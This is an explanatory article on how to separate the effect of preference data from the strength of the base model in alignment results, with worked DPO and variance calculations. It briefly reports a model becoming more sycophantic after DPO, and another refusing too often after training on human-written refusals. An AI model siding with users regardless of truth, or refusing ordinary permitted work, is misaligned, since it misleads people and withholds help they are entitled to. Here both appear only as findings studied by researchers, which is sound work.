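# Telling the effect of preference data from the strength of the base model in alignment results

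## What is being compared when a paper says its preference data are better?

Preference data consist of prompts that each come with two responses, one marked as better than the other. Developers use them late in a language model's training to make it more helpful or less willing to assist with harmful requests. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has produced many such datasets. A paper that introduces one usually reports that a model trained on it outscored some other model. But the score also depends on the model that the preference training started from, the training settings and the test, so it is hard to tell how much of a good result is due to the data.

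### From pretraining to preference training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A pretrained model can continue a text but often handles instructions badly, so developers apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses to prompts. Preference training usually follows, and many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

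*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili that was pretrained on 2.8 trillion tokens, then trained with SFT on fewer than 100,000 examples and preference training on just over 100,000 pairs. In one pair, the prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus, the rejected response is the SFT model's answer, and the chosen response is a polite refusal written by a person. The team also tried having the SFT model write the refusal, using a hidden instruction to refuse. By the team's account, the human-written refusals were so improbable under this model that training on them made it refuse too often and forget earlier abilities. The self-written refusals avoided both problems. Both versions had the same prompt and a refusal as the chosen response, and they differed only in whether a person or the model wrote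 it.

### Reward models and DPO

The older way to use such pairs trains a second model, the reward model, which gives a prompt *x* and a response *y* a score *r(x, y)*. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. In the next stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

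$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL term measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty the model could wander into responses unlike any that the reward model learned to judge.

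Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to the objective above has an exact form, which lets one write the reward in terms of the language model and the reference model alone. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that ordinary training can minimize. Its building block is a shift, Δ(*y*), which compares the probability that the model now gives a response with the probability that the reference model gives it:

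$$\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The loss sets the shift of the chosen response, *y<sub>w</sub>*, against the shift of the rejected one, *y<sub>l</sub>*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

When training starts from the reference model, both shifts are initially 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair, good or bad. Suppose β is 0.1, the value in the Bilibili recipe. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the term inside σ becomes 1 and the loss drops to about 0.31.

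DPO uses the reference model as its baseline. It trains the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one *more than the reference model did*, by a margin, and gives extra weight to pairs on which the model has so far moved the wrong way. The same pairs can therefore produce different updates in different models. The loss can also fall without the chosen response becoming more probable, because it depends only on the difference between how far the two responses' log-probabilities have shifted from the reference model's. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes how training on pairs of similar responses often makes both less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

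### The model that preference training starts from

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but has not had any post-training, which means SFT and everything that follows it. The starting checkpoint is the model from which preference training begins. The two are rarely the same, but papers sometimes use the same term for both. For example, *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, calls the reference model in DPO the "base model".

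*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, identifies each part of a training run. The base model is Olmo-3-1025-7B, and SFT on it produced the starting checkpoint, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT. The preference dataset is Dolci-Instruct-DPO, and the recipe is DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data), with 32 pairs per update, a learning rate of one millionth and β set to 5. The order of training stages varies between projects. According to the list of models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO, so its DPO data acted on a model that reinforcement learning had already changed.

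Even the base model may have been trained on some instruction data. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining near the end of pretraining, using a smaller and more selective mix of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the mix often includes instructions and answers. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models do this. In Olmo 3, instruction data made up 6.1% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix, and part of it came from an SFT dataset that the same institute had built for an earlier model. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning made up about another 8%. When Ettinger and colleagues removed both kinds of data from a trial mix and kept the total number of tokens constant, the base model's average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and its mathematics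 score fell from 48.7 to 43.1.

In a sharper test, Li and colleagues took one checkpoint from late in pretraining and trained two copies for another 50,000 steps, adding 7% instruction data for one of them. That copy scored 51.21 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 43.75 for the other, and 28.89 against 12.81 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The experiment involved no preference data, but it bears on preference data comparisons because two models labeled "base" can differ widely in ability before post-training, and because, as Li and colleagues observe, public reports rarely mention whether pretraining included instruction data.

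### One score, four inputs

It helps to write the outcome of an experiment as a function:

$$Y(\text{base}, \text{data}, \text{recipe}, \text{evaluation})$$

The first slot holds the starting checkpoint, and with it the base model underneath. The second holds the preference dataset. The recipe is the training algorithm, its settings and the amount of training. The evaluation is the test together with its scoring method. With *b* for the base, *d* for the data, and the recipe and evaluation held fixed, three quantities follow:

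- **Dataset effect** in base *b*: Y(*b*, *d*₁) − Y(*b*, *d*₀), the change from swapping dataset *d*₀ for *d*₁.
- **Base effect** with dataset *d*: Y(*b*₁, *d*) − Y(*b*₀, *d*), the change from swapping the base model or starting checkpoint.
- **Interaction**: the dataset effect in *b*₁ minus the dataset effect in *b*₀.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide numbers for these formulas in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They trained eight starting checkpoints with DPO on each of five public preference datasets, kept the training settings constant, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. Three checkpoints and three datasets are enough here.

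| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | ORPO data | UltraFeedback | TuluDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on Tülu data | 50.09 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 53.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after SFT on Tülu data | 56.55 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 59.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B after its developers' own SFT | 46.61 | 45.69 | 49.55 | 50.87 |

In the Llama checkpoint, the dataset effect of using the ORPO data instead of UltraFeedback is +0.70, which might disappear with another random seed. In SmolLM3, the same swap lowers the score by 3.86 points. The interaction is −4.56, several times the dataset effect in Llama and opposite in sign. The base effect of moving from Llama to Qwen with TuluDPO data is +5.60, more than double the largest dataset effect in the Llama row. Because those two checkpoints had the same SFT data, their difference comes mainly from the base models. Moving to SmolLM3 changes both the base model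 and the SFT data.

The scores after training can also be compared with the "before DPO" column. Training on the ORPO data raised Llama's score by 2.00 points over the starting checkpoint and lowered SmolLM3's by 0.92. These figures compare training with no training, so they mix the effect of these particular pairs with whatever effect the recipe would have had on any pairs.

The choice of evaluation can also reverse the verdict on a dataset. One of the five datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming tasks. Training on it raised the Llama checkpoint's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.93 to 70.68, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05.

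### What "quality" refers to

Papers use the word "quality" for the preference pairs themselves, for how much the pairs improve one model, and for how much they improve results across many models. Evidence for one does not support the others.

Researchers can measure the properties of preference pairs without training a model on them. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) divides the construction of a pair into choosing a prompt, sampling two responses, and labeling which is better. Each step can be done well or badly. Labels are noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowd workers, and of about 73% among labelers at OpenAI. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, an independent reward model agreed with the label on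 only 70–80% of pairs. Either the label or the reward model can be wrong, so this figure doesn't give an exact error rate for the labels. The same team had a language model grade the prompts for difficulty and clarity, and it rated 35% of those in HelpSteer, a dataset aimed at helpfulness, as average or worse.

Researchers disagree about which properties matter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected responses had little effect. Ettinger and colleagues built the Olmo 3 preference data on another view, called delta learning, which holds that the gap in quality between the two responses matters most. Further SFT on responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse, but the same kind of responses became useful when the team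 paired them with much weaker ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The two findings may be compatible, since the Olmo model had already learned about as much as it could from imitation and needed a contrast to learn more. If so, how much a property matters depends on what the model has already learned.

The gain in a single model can be defined precisely for one pair as the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference in validation score between training the model with the pair and training it without. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from this definition in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. Measuring the effect for 5,000 pairs would take 5,001 training runs, so they estimate it from gradients, the directions in which each pair would push the model's parameters. By these estimates, different pairs were valuable for different models, and they conclude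 that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. For a whole dataset, the corresponding quantity is the dataset effect in one starting checkpoint.

A claim that a dataset improves results across models is a claim about its effect on each of those models. Djuhera and colleagues filtered and combined their five datasets into a new one, UltraMix, whose final version had the highest average score on all eight checkpoints. That is far broader support than most datasets have. However, they revised the mixture after seeing where its first version fell short, then reported results on the same 14 benchmarks, so part of the lead may come from fitting the mixture to those benchmarks.

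### What papers claim

The most modest claim is that a recipe produced a good model. Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3.1 Think 32B the strongest reasoning model with fully open data and code at its release. This claim is about one value of Y, and the credit goes to the whole pipeline.

A paper may also claim that preference training improved its model. Li and colleagues report an average score of 2.318 out of 3 after DPO, compared with 2.295 before it. The starting checkpoint is the same, but the preference data and the training recipe were introduced together, so the comparison can't separate their contributions to any improvement.

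Some papers attribute a behaviour to particular data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, the habit of siding with the user, more than doubled after DPO. When training restarted from the same SFT checkpoint, the delta-learning pairs alone produced a higher rate than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. This difference is an effect of the dataset, measured from one starting checkpoint. Pan and colleagues name a more specific cause within the data, the quality of the chosen responses, which they varied while holding the rejected responses fixed.

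The boldest claim a paper can make is that one dataset is better than another, without specifying a model, recipe or test. In the averages that Djuhera and colleagues report, the ORPO data score higher than UltraFeedback with three starting checkpoints (Llama, Qwen and Apertus) and lower with the other five, so the ranking depends on which checkpoints a paper tests.

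## Why do comparisons between finished models mislead about their data?

Models from different research groups usually differ in base model, SFT data and training recipe as well as preference data, so a higher score could come from any of these. Statisticians call it confounding when a second cause varies along with the one of interest, so that the outcome can't be attributed to either.

Separating the causes takes an experiment that changes one and holds the others still. Djuhera and colleagues come close to this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They gave both base models SFT on the same data, with settings that differed only in weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly during training. They then trained each resulting checkpoint with DPO on each of five datasets, always for one epoch with the same learning rate, batch size and β. TuluDPO and the ORPO data cover many kinds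 of task, and UltraFeedback, like HelpSteer, aims at helpfulness. These are the average scores on the 14 benchmarks:

| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | TuluDPO | ORPO data | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 |
| Qwen | 56.55 | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 57.02 | 58.11 |

### A worked example

TuluDPO scores higher than UltraFeedback on both base models, by 2.57 points on Llama and 1.17 points on Qwen. But suppose one group trains Llama on TuluDPO and publishes a score of 53.96, while another trains Qwen on UltraFeedback and publishes 58.39. A reader who sees only these two results might conclude from the 4.43-point gap that UltraFeedback is the better dataset.

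Adding and subtracting the score of Llama with UltraFeedback, 51.39, splits the lead in two:

$$58.39 - 53.96 = \underbrace{(58.39 - 51.39)}_{\text{base effect: } +7.00} + \underbrace{(51.39 - 53.96)}_{\text{dataset effect: } -2.57} = 4.43$$

The better base model adds 7.00 points and the weaker dataset subtracts 2.57. Calculating the split through Qwen with TuluDPO instead gives a base effect of 5.60 and a dataset effect of −1.17. Both splits add up to 4.43, but their parts differ by 1.40 points, which is the interaction. Even all four scores therefore don't give a single figure for how much of the lead is due to the data. A reader with only two published scores can't calculate either split.

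There are 20 ways to compare Qwen trained on one dataset with Llama trained on a different one. Qwen scores higher in all 20, since even its worst result, 57.02 with HelpSteer, is above Llama's best. In nine of them, Qwen's dataset is also the better one when both datasets are used to train the same base model, and in another nine it is the worse one. The remaining two compare HelpSteer with Code-Preference-Pairs, and which of these is better depends on the base. The comparison therefore identifies the better dataset no more reliably than a coin toss. Matching the models by size wouldn't have helped, because Qwen is already slightly smaller than Llama.

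Language models tuned to work with tables are a real example, though they involve instruction data rather than preference data. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the published models differed in their starting models as well as their training data. TableLlama started from a variant of Llama 2, TableLLM from CodeLlama, and Table-GPT from GPT-3.5. The researchers therefore trained the same three starting models on the published datasets. With TableLLM's data, accuracy on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, was 26.7% for OLMo 7B, 32.3% for Mistral 7B and 37.7% for Phi 3 Small. On an adapted version of WikiTQ, the original TableLLM scored 72.5%, while OLMo trained on its data scored 66.8% and Mistral scored 76.0%. An attempt to reproduce TableLLM's result could therefore look like a failure or an improvement,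 depending on the starting model.

Deng and colleagues' own conclusion that far fewer examples can be enough has the same weakness. They base it on results like Mistral's score of 70.6% on a table test called HiTab, after training on 107,000 examples chosen from TableLlama's 2 million. The original TableLlama scored 64.7%. But the base model changed along with the number of examples, and Phi scored only 63.6% after training on the same 107,000.

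### How much of the variation comes from the base model

The ten scores after DPO also show how much each factor matters overall. A standard method, two-way analysis of variance, writes each score as a sum:

$$Y_{bd} = \mu + \alpha_b + \delta_d + \varepsilon_{bd}$$

Here μ is the mean of all ten scores, 54.96. The base term α is the difference between a base model's average and that mean, which is +3.36 for Qwen and −3.36 for Llama. The dataset term δ is the same difference for each dataset, and ranges from +1.80 for TuluDPO to −1.23 for HelpSteer. The remainder, ε, is the interaction. The squares of each term, summed over the ten cells, are 112.6 for the base, 11.1 for the dataset and 1.5 for the interaction, or about 90%, 9% and 1% of the total.

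Yet the five datasets rank in nearly the same order on both base models. Only HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs trade places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). In this experiment, the base model sets the level of the scores but has little influence on the ranking of the datasets. Two base models are too few to show that rankings carry over in general.

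The 1% for interaction is the least certain of the three shares. Djuhera and colleagues trained each combination only once, so that 1% includes both real interaction and random variation between runs. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points per run would be enough to produce all of it. That much variation is plausible on a single test. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of one preference-training method with the same start and data scored 47.8 and 50.3. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the gap between two methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.46 points over three seeds. An average over 14 tests should vary less, but how much less is unknown without repeated runs.

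The shares of variation credited to the base model and the dataset also depend on which models and datasets are compared. Djuhera and colleagues ran the same five datasets on six more starting checkpoints, whose developers had done their own SFT: Apertus-8B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM3-3B, Instella-3B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. TuluDPO gave the highest average on every one of them. Over all eight checkpoints, the base share rises to 97.5%, mainly because the list now includes much smaller models with scores in the 30s. Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-7B started within 0.14 points of each other, and for those two alone the base accounts for 15% of the variation and the dataset for 81%. Both calculations use the same datasets, so neither percentage measures how much preference data matter in general.

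The same thing happens outside language models. *TabReliBench* (2026), which evaluates models that make predictions from tables of data, splits its scores in the same way. In regression tasks, the shares due to the model and to the interaction grew when the comparison included a wider range of models.

The choice of test matters just as much. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a required format or length, which is closer to the purpose of preference training than a science exam is. On IFEval alone, Llama and Qwen average 73.5 and 73.6 over the five datasets. The base share is then practically zero, the dataset share is 82%, and the interaction share is 18%. The 90% figure comes from an average made up mostly of tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. None of the 14 benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the shares for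 refusal can't be estimated from these scores.

For each of the six additional checkpoints, Djuhera and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset. They took those settings from the developers' own papers, so some checkpoints had different settings from the rest. SmolLM2 had two epochs of DPO where the others had one, and OLMo-2-1B had a β of 0.5 where the others had 5. The calculation over eight checkpoints therefore counts differences in SFT data and recipe as part of "base".

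The other caution is that, for all six checkpoints, the averages for the ORPO data and UltraFeedback are swapped between the paper's summary table and the detailed tables in its appendix. In the summary, SmolLM3 scores 45.69 with the ORPO data and 49.55 with UltraFeedback, and in the appendix these figures are reversed. If the appendix is right, the ORPO data beat UltraFeedback on seven of the eight checkpoints instead of three. Using the ORPO data in place of UltraFeedback would then raise SmolLM3's score by 3.86 points instead of lowering it, and the interaction with Llama would be +3.16 instead of −4.56. The reversal between Llama and SmolLM3 in the summary table may therefore be only a labelling error. The results for TuluDPO, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs are the same in both places.

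### Why gains over the starting score do not remove the base effect

A common remedy is to report how much each model improved over its starting checkpoint. This removes the head start of a better base, and it works fairly well for Llama and Qwen, which gained an average of 1.52 and 1.77 points across the five datasets. In 18 comparisons between the two bases, the same dataset is better on both, and that dataset shows the larger gain in 17 of them.

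The exception shows what the remedy leaves behind. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Qwen by 1.56 points and UltraFeedback raised Llama by 1.30, so the coding dataset looks better. On either base, however, UltraFeedback gives the higher score. Writing *G*(*b*, *d*) for the gain of base *b* from dataset *d*, the difference between two reported gains is

$$G(b_1,d_1) - G(b_0,d_0) = \big[Y(b_1,d_1) - Y(b_1,d_0)\big] + \big[G(b_1,d_0) - G(b_0,d_0)\big]$$

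The first bracket is the dataset effect in *b*₁. The second is the difference between the two bases' gains from the *same* dataset, and subtracting the starting scores does not remove it. In the example, the dataset effect in Qwen is −0.28, but Qwen gained 0.54 points more than Llama from UltraFeedback, so the sum is +0.26, which has the wrong sign.

One reason for unequal gains is headroom, the distance between a model's starting score and the best it could reach. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama started at 12.08 and Qwen at 36.21. The ORPO data raised Llama by 8.31 points and TuluDPO raised Qwen by 6.92. Comparing these gains would wrongly favor ORPO, since TuluDPO gives the higher MATH score on both models. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Llama started higher, at 76.19 against Qwen's 71.27. UltraFeedback raised Qwen by 3.66 points and TuluDPO raised Llama by 3.29, so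 the same comparison would wrongly favor UltraFeedback, although TuluDPO again gives the higher score on both models.

Dividing each gain by the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score corrects both cases. On MATH, the ORPO data then close 9.5% of Llama's gap, and TuluDPO closes 10.8% of Qwen's. But the adjustment fails for the averages discussed at the start, where Code-Preference-Pairs close 3.6% of Qwen's gap and UltraFeedback closes 2.6% of Llama's. Much of that mismatch has little to do with headroom, so no correction based on the starting score alone could account for it. Training on the coding pairs lowered Llama's score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge by 9.90 points, while Qwen's score rose slightly, from 59.22 to 59.56.

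Low starting scores can also make comparisons misleading. SmolLM2 could barely program before DPO, scoring 1.22 on the coding test HumanEval, and Code-Preference-Pairs raised it only to 2.44. HelpSteer, which has few coding tasks, raised OLMo-2-1B from 19.88 to 26.83. Code-Preference-Pairs gives the higher score on each of the two checkpoints, but comparing these two gains makes HelpSteer look like by far the better dataset for coding. SmolLM2 had nearly 99 points left to gain, but it lacked the ability that the preference data might have strengthened.

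Over the eight checkpoints, gains from TuluDPO ranged from 1.27 points in SmolLM2 to 4.34 in OLMo-2-1B. These two started less than a point apart on the overall average, so unequal headroom probably doesn't explain the difference, though their different recipes may explain part of it. All five datasets raised OLMo-2-1B by at least 1.70 points. A paper could thus report a larger improvement from training OLMo-2-1B on HelpSteer than another reports from training SmolLM2 on TuluDPO, even though TuluDPO was the best of the five datasets for both models. Using gains instead of scores in the analysis of variance is well worth doing, since it lowers the base model's share of the variation over all eight checkpoints from 97.5% to 28% and raises the dataset's share to a little over half, but it doesn't remove the checkpoint's effect.

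### What else changes with the dataset

Even with the starting checkpoint fixed, swapping one dataset for another can change the number of pairs as well as their quality. TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs, while HelpSteer comes from 10,681 prompts. At 128 pairs per update, one epoch takes about 2,130 updates with TuluDPO but only about 83 with HelpSteer, assuming one pair per prompt. TuluDPO's 3.52-point advantage over HelpSteer in Llama is therefore a fair basis for choosing between the full datasets, but it doesn't show that a typical TuluDPO pair improves the model more than a typical HelpSteer pair.

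The datasets also overlap, since UltraFeedback is one of the sources of TuluDPO. TuluDPO may also have had an advantage, because its makers built it for Llama-3.1 models, and Djuhera and colleagues took their DPO settings for Llama and Qwen from the same makers. Settings tuned for one dataset can give weaker results with another. But TuluDPO also came first on three of the additional checkpoints, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2 and OLMo-2-1B, which were trained with other settings, including higher learning rates. The settings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, though Djuhera and colleagues did not tune them separately for each of the five datasets.

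Filtering a dataset tests the pairs more directly. The reward model that agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of the five datasets was not fully independent of them, because its training data included UltraFeedback. When Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs on which it disagreed with the label, the average score rose in all ten combinations of dataset and base model, by between 0.46 and 1.54 points. Each filtered set was smaller than the original, so the gain did not come from more training. The gain also seems to depend on which pairs were removed. In a separate trial with a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, dropping the disputed pairs raised the scores of both models, while keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps in reward lowered them. The paper does not report a comparison in which the same number of pairs was removed at random, which would have settled the question.

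These are respectable improvements for a cleaner dataset, but a comparison between finished models would hide them. The largest is 1.54 points, less than a quarter of the average difference of 6.71 points between Qwen and Llama.

UltraMix, the mixture that the team curated from all five datasets, shows the same disproportion. About 81% of it comes from TuluDPO, so it is largely a filtered version of the strongest dataset with additions from the others. Mixtures filtered only by reward model or only by prompt quality scored below TuluDPO on both Llama and Qwen. The full recipe, which also balanced task types, beat TuluDPO on all eight checkpoints by 1.11 to 2.49 points, with 30% fewer pairs. Even taken at face value, that lead is small compared with the effect of the base model. Llama scored 56.04 after training on UltraMix, while Qwen scored 56.55 before any preference training.

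## How have papers credited their data when base models differed or were unreleased?

Outsiders can check a claim about preference data by repeating the training and changing either the data or the base model while keeping the other fixed. To do this in full, they need both to be public. A base model counts as public here if its weights are available, even if its developer keeps the pretraining text private.

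| Base model | Preference data | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Repeat the training, then swap the base or the data and measure the change |
| Unreleased | Public | Inspect the data and train other models on them, but not measure their effect in the original model |
| Public | Unreleased | Train the same base on other data and compare the result with the developer's finished model |
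| Unreleased | Unreleased | Test the finished model, if the developer gives access, and judge whatever experiments the developer published |

A company can run a well-controlled experiment on a model it never releases, and a team that releases everything can still promote a comparison in which several variables changed at once.

### Zephyr and the Llama 2 chat models

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes Zephyr-7B, a chat model that a Hugging Face team built from a public base model and public datasets. The team trained Mistral 7B with SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, then with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had rated. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. The team reported this result in the abstract and concluded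 that preference learning was critical to it.

The two models differ in base model, size, SFT data, preference data and training algorithm. The team chose Mistral 7B for its strength, noting that it matched LLaMA 34B on many tests. Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of that base had already scored 6.84 without UltraFeedback, level with Llama 2-Chat 70B. The choice of base may therefore explain much of why a 7B model could compete.

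Their more useful evidence comes from training Mistral 7B itself in four ways. AlpacaEval, the other test, measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, with no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
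| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07 |

One epoch of DPO from a fixed starting checkpoint added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 percentage points on AlpacaEval, the latter well within the reported uncertainty of about 1.2. The released Zephyr had three epochs of DPO, which apparently added another 0.34 points on MT-Bench, so nearly half of the total gain on MT-Bench came from longer training.

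The starting checkpoint made the largest difference in the table. Training on the same pairs with the same algorithm gave a score of 7.00 after SFT and 4.76 without it, because the model that skipped SFT never properly learned the chat format. The training method also mattered. Imitating the best responses in UltraFeedback lowered the score, while contrasting them with worse ones raised it.

None of these runs used a second preference dataset. They support the claim that preference training with UltraFeedback improved this checkpoint, but they can't show that UltraFeedback is better than the data behind Llama 2-Chat. Showing that would require training either Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, which anyone can do, or Mistral on Meta's data, which only Meta has.

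GPT-4 also rated the training data and graded the tests. Tunstall and colleagues call this their main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own judgments or outputs. Part of the gain could therefore come from a better fit to what GPT-4 rates highly. On MMLU, which has fixed answers, Llama 2-Chat 70B led by 69.83 to 61.44.

### Two papers that credited the base model

Two other papers from 2023 gave most of the credit to pretraining. Both used instruction data and SFT, so their findings apply to preference data only by analogy.

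In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. The researchers concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that a little good data is enough to teach them how to present it.

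The LIMA paper calls its model's win over DaVinci003 striking because OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 on human preferences, supposedly a better method than SFT. But DaVinci003 also had a different, unreleased base model, so the result can't rank the two methods. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because the team trained it from the same base as LIMA, LLaMA 65B, using 52,000 public examples. People tended to prefer LIMA, so Alpaca's extra data did not make up for whatever advantages LIMA's 1,000 examples had. The two datasets differ in their prompts and in who wrote the responses, as well as in size.

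To separate these properties, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on several datasets with the same settings, and ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses on a scale from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style raised the average score by 0.5 compared with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger brought no further gain. These comparisons all use one base model, so they measure the effect of the data, and they support the claim about quality. The claim about pretraining has weaker support because none of them changes the base model while keeping the data fixed. The researchers inferred the power of pretraining from how little fine-tuning data they needed.

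In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained three base models, GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, to imitate ChatGPT, using different amounts of its published conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, adding conversations improved scores little and sometimes lowered them, while larger base models did steadily better. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

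This design comes closer to separating the effect of the data from that of the base model, but it has two limits. First, the researchers used size as a proxy for the quality of the base, as they acknowledge, and moving from GPT-2 to LLaMA also changes the pretraining data and the architecture. Second, they mainly varied the *amount* of one broad kind of data. When they instead trained on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that adding general conversation data could not make up for a weak base on tests the conversations barely covered.

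### Anthropic's public data and unreleased models

In 2022 Anthropic released a preference dataset, usually called HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), without the models that produced it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked to models with 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in conversations about ordinary tasks, and the more harmful one in conversations where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

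The helpfulness data came in three stages. About 44,000 comparisons used responses from the initial model. Another 52,000 used responses that a preference model chose as the best of several, usually 16. The final 22,000 used responses from models that the team retrained roughly every week on the latest feedback. Models trained with the final batch won more comparisons, but they also had about 20% more data and better settings.

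Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on one 52B model. One run used the 44,000 initial comparisons, and the other used a mixture of about 15,000 from each stage. The runs had equal amounts of data and identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is an effect of the dataset, and it is better controlled than many in fully open papers. It is less certain what in the data caused it. The team warns that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better responses.

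Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on the 52B model, but they can study the data. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined a training set of about 76,000 pairs, less than half of what Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 choose the better response four times for each pair. Its choice matched the original label at least three times in 51,714 pairs and apparently went against it in 20,938. The team removed the remaining 3,604 pairs, in which the votes were evenly split, the chosen response was toxic, the two responses were identical or one was empty.

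The 20,938 disputed pairs stayed in the dataset. The paper's description implies that they were given GPT-4's label, although the definition of their category mistakenly repeats the one for pairs on which GPT-4 agreed. If so, the "cleaning" was mostly relabeling, reversing about 29% of the pairs that remained and removing less than 5% of the original set.

Liu and colleagues then trained two open models with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, using the same settings. The reward model Starling-34B scored the answers; less negative scores are better.

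| Test prompts | Pythia-2.8B, original | Pythia-2.8B, cleaned | LLaMA-7B, original | LLaMA-7B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −10.3 | −9.5 | −9.7 | −8.9 |
| Helpfulness | −10.0 | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.0 |
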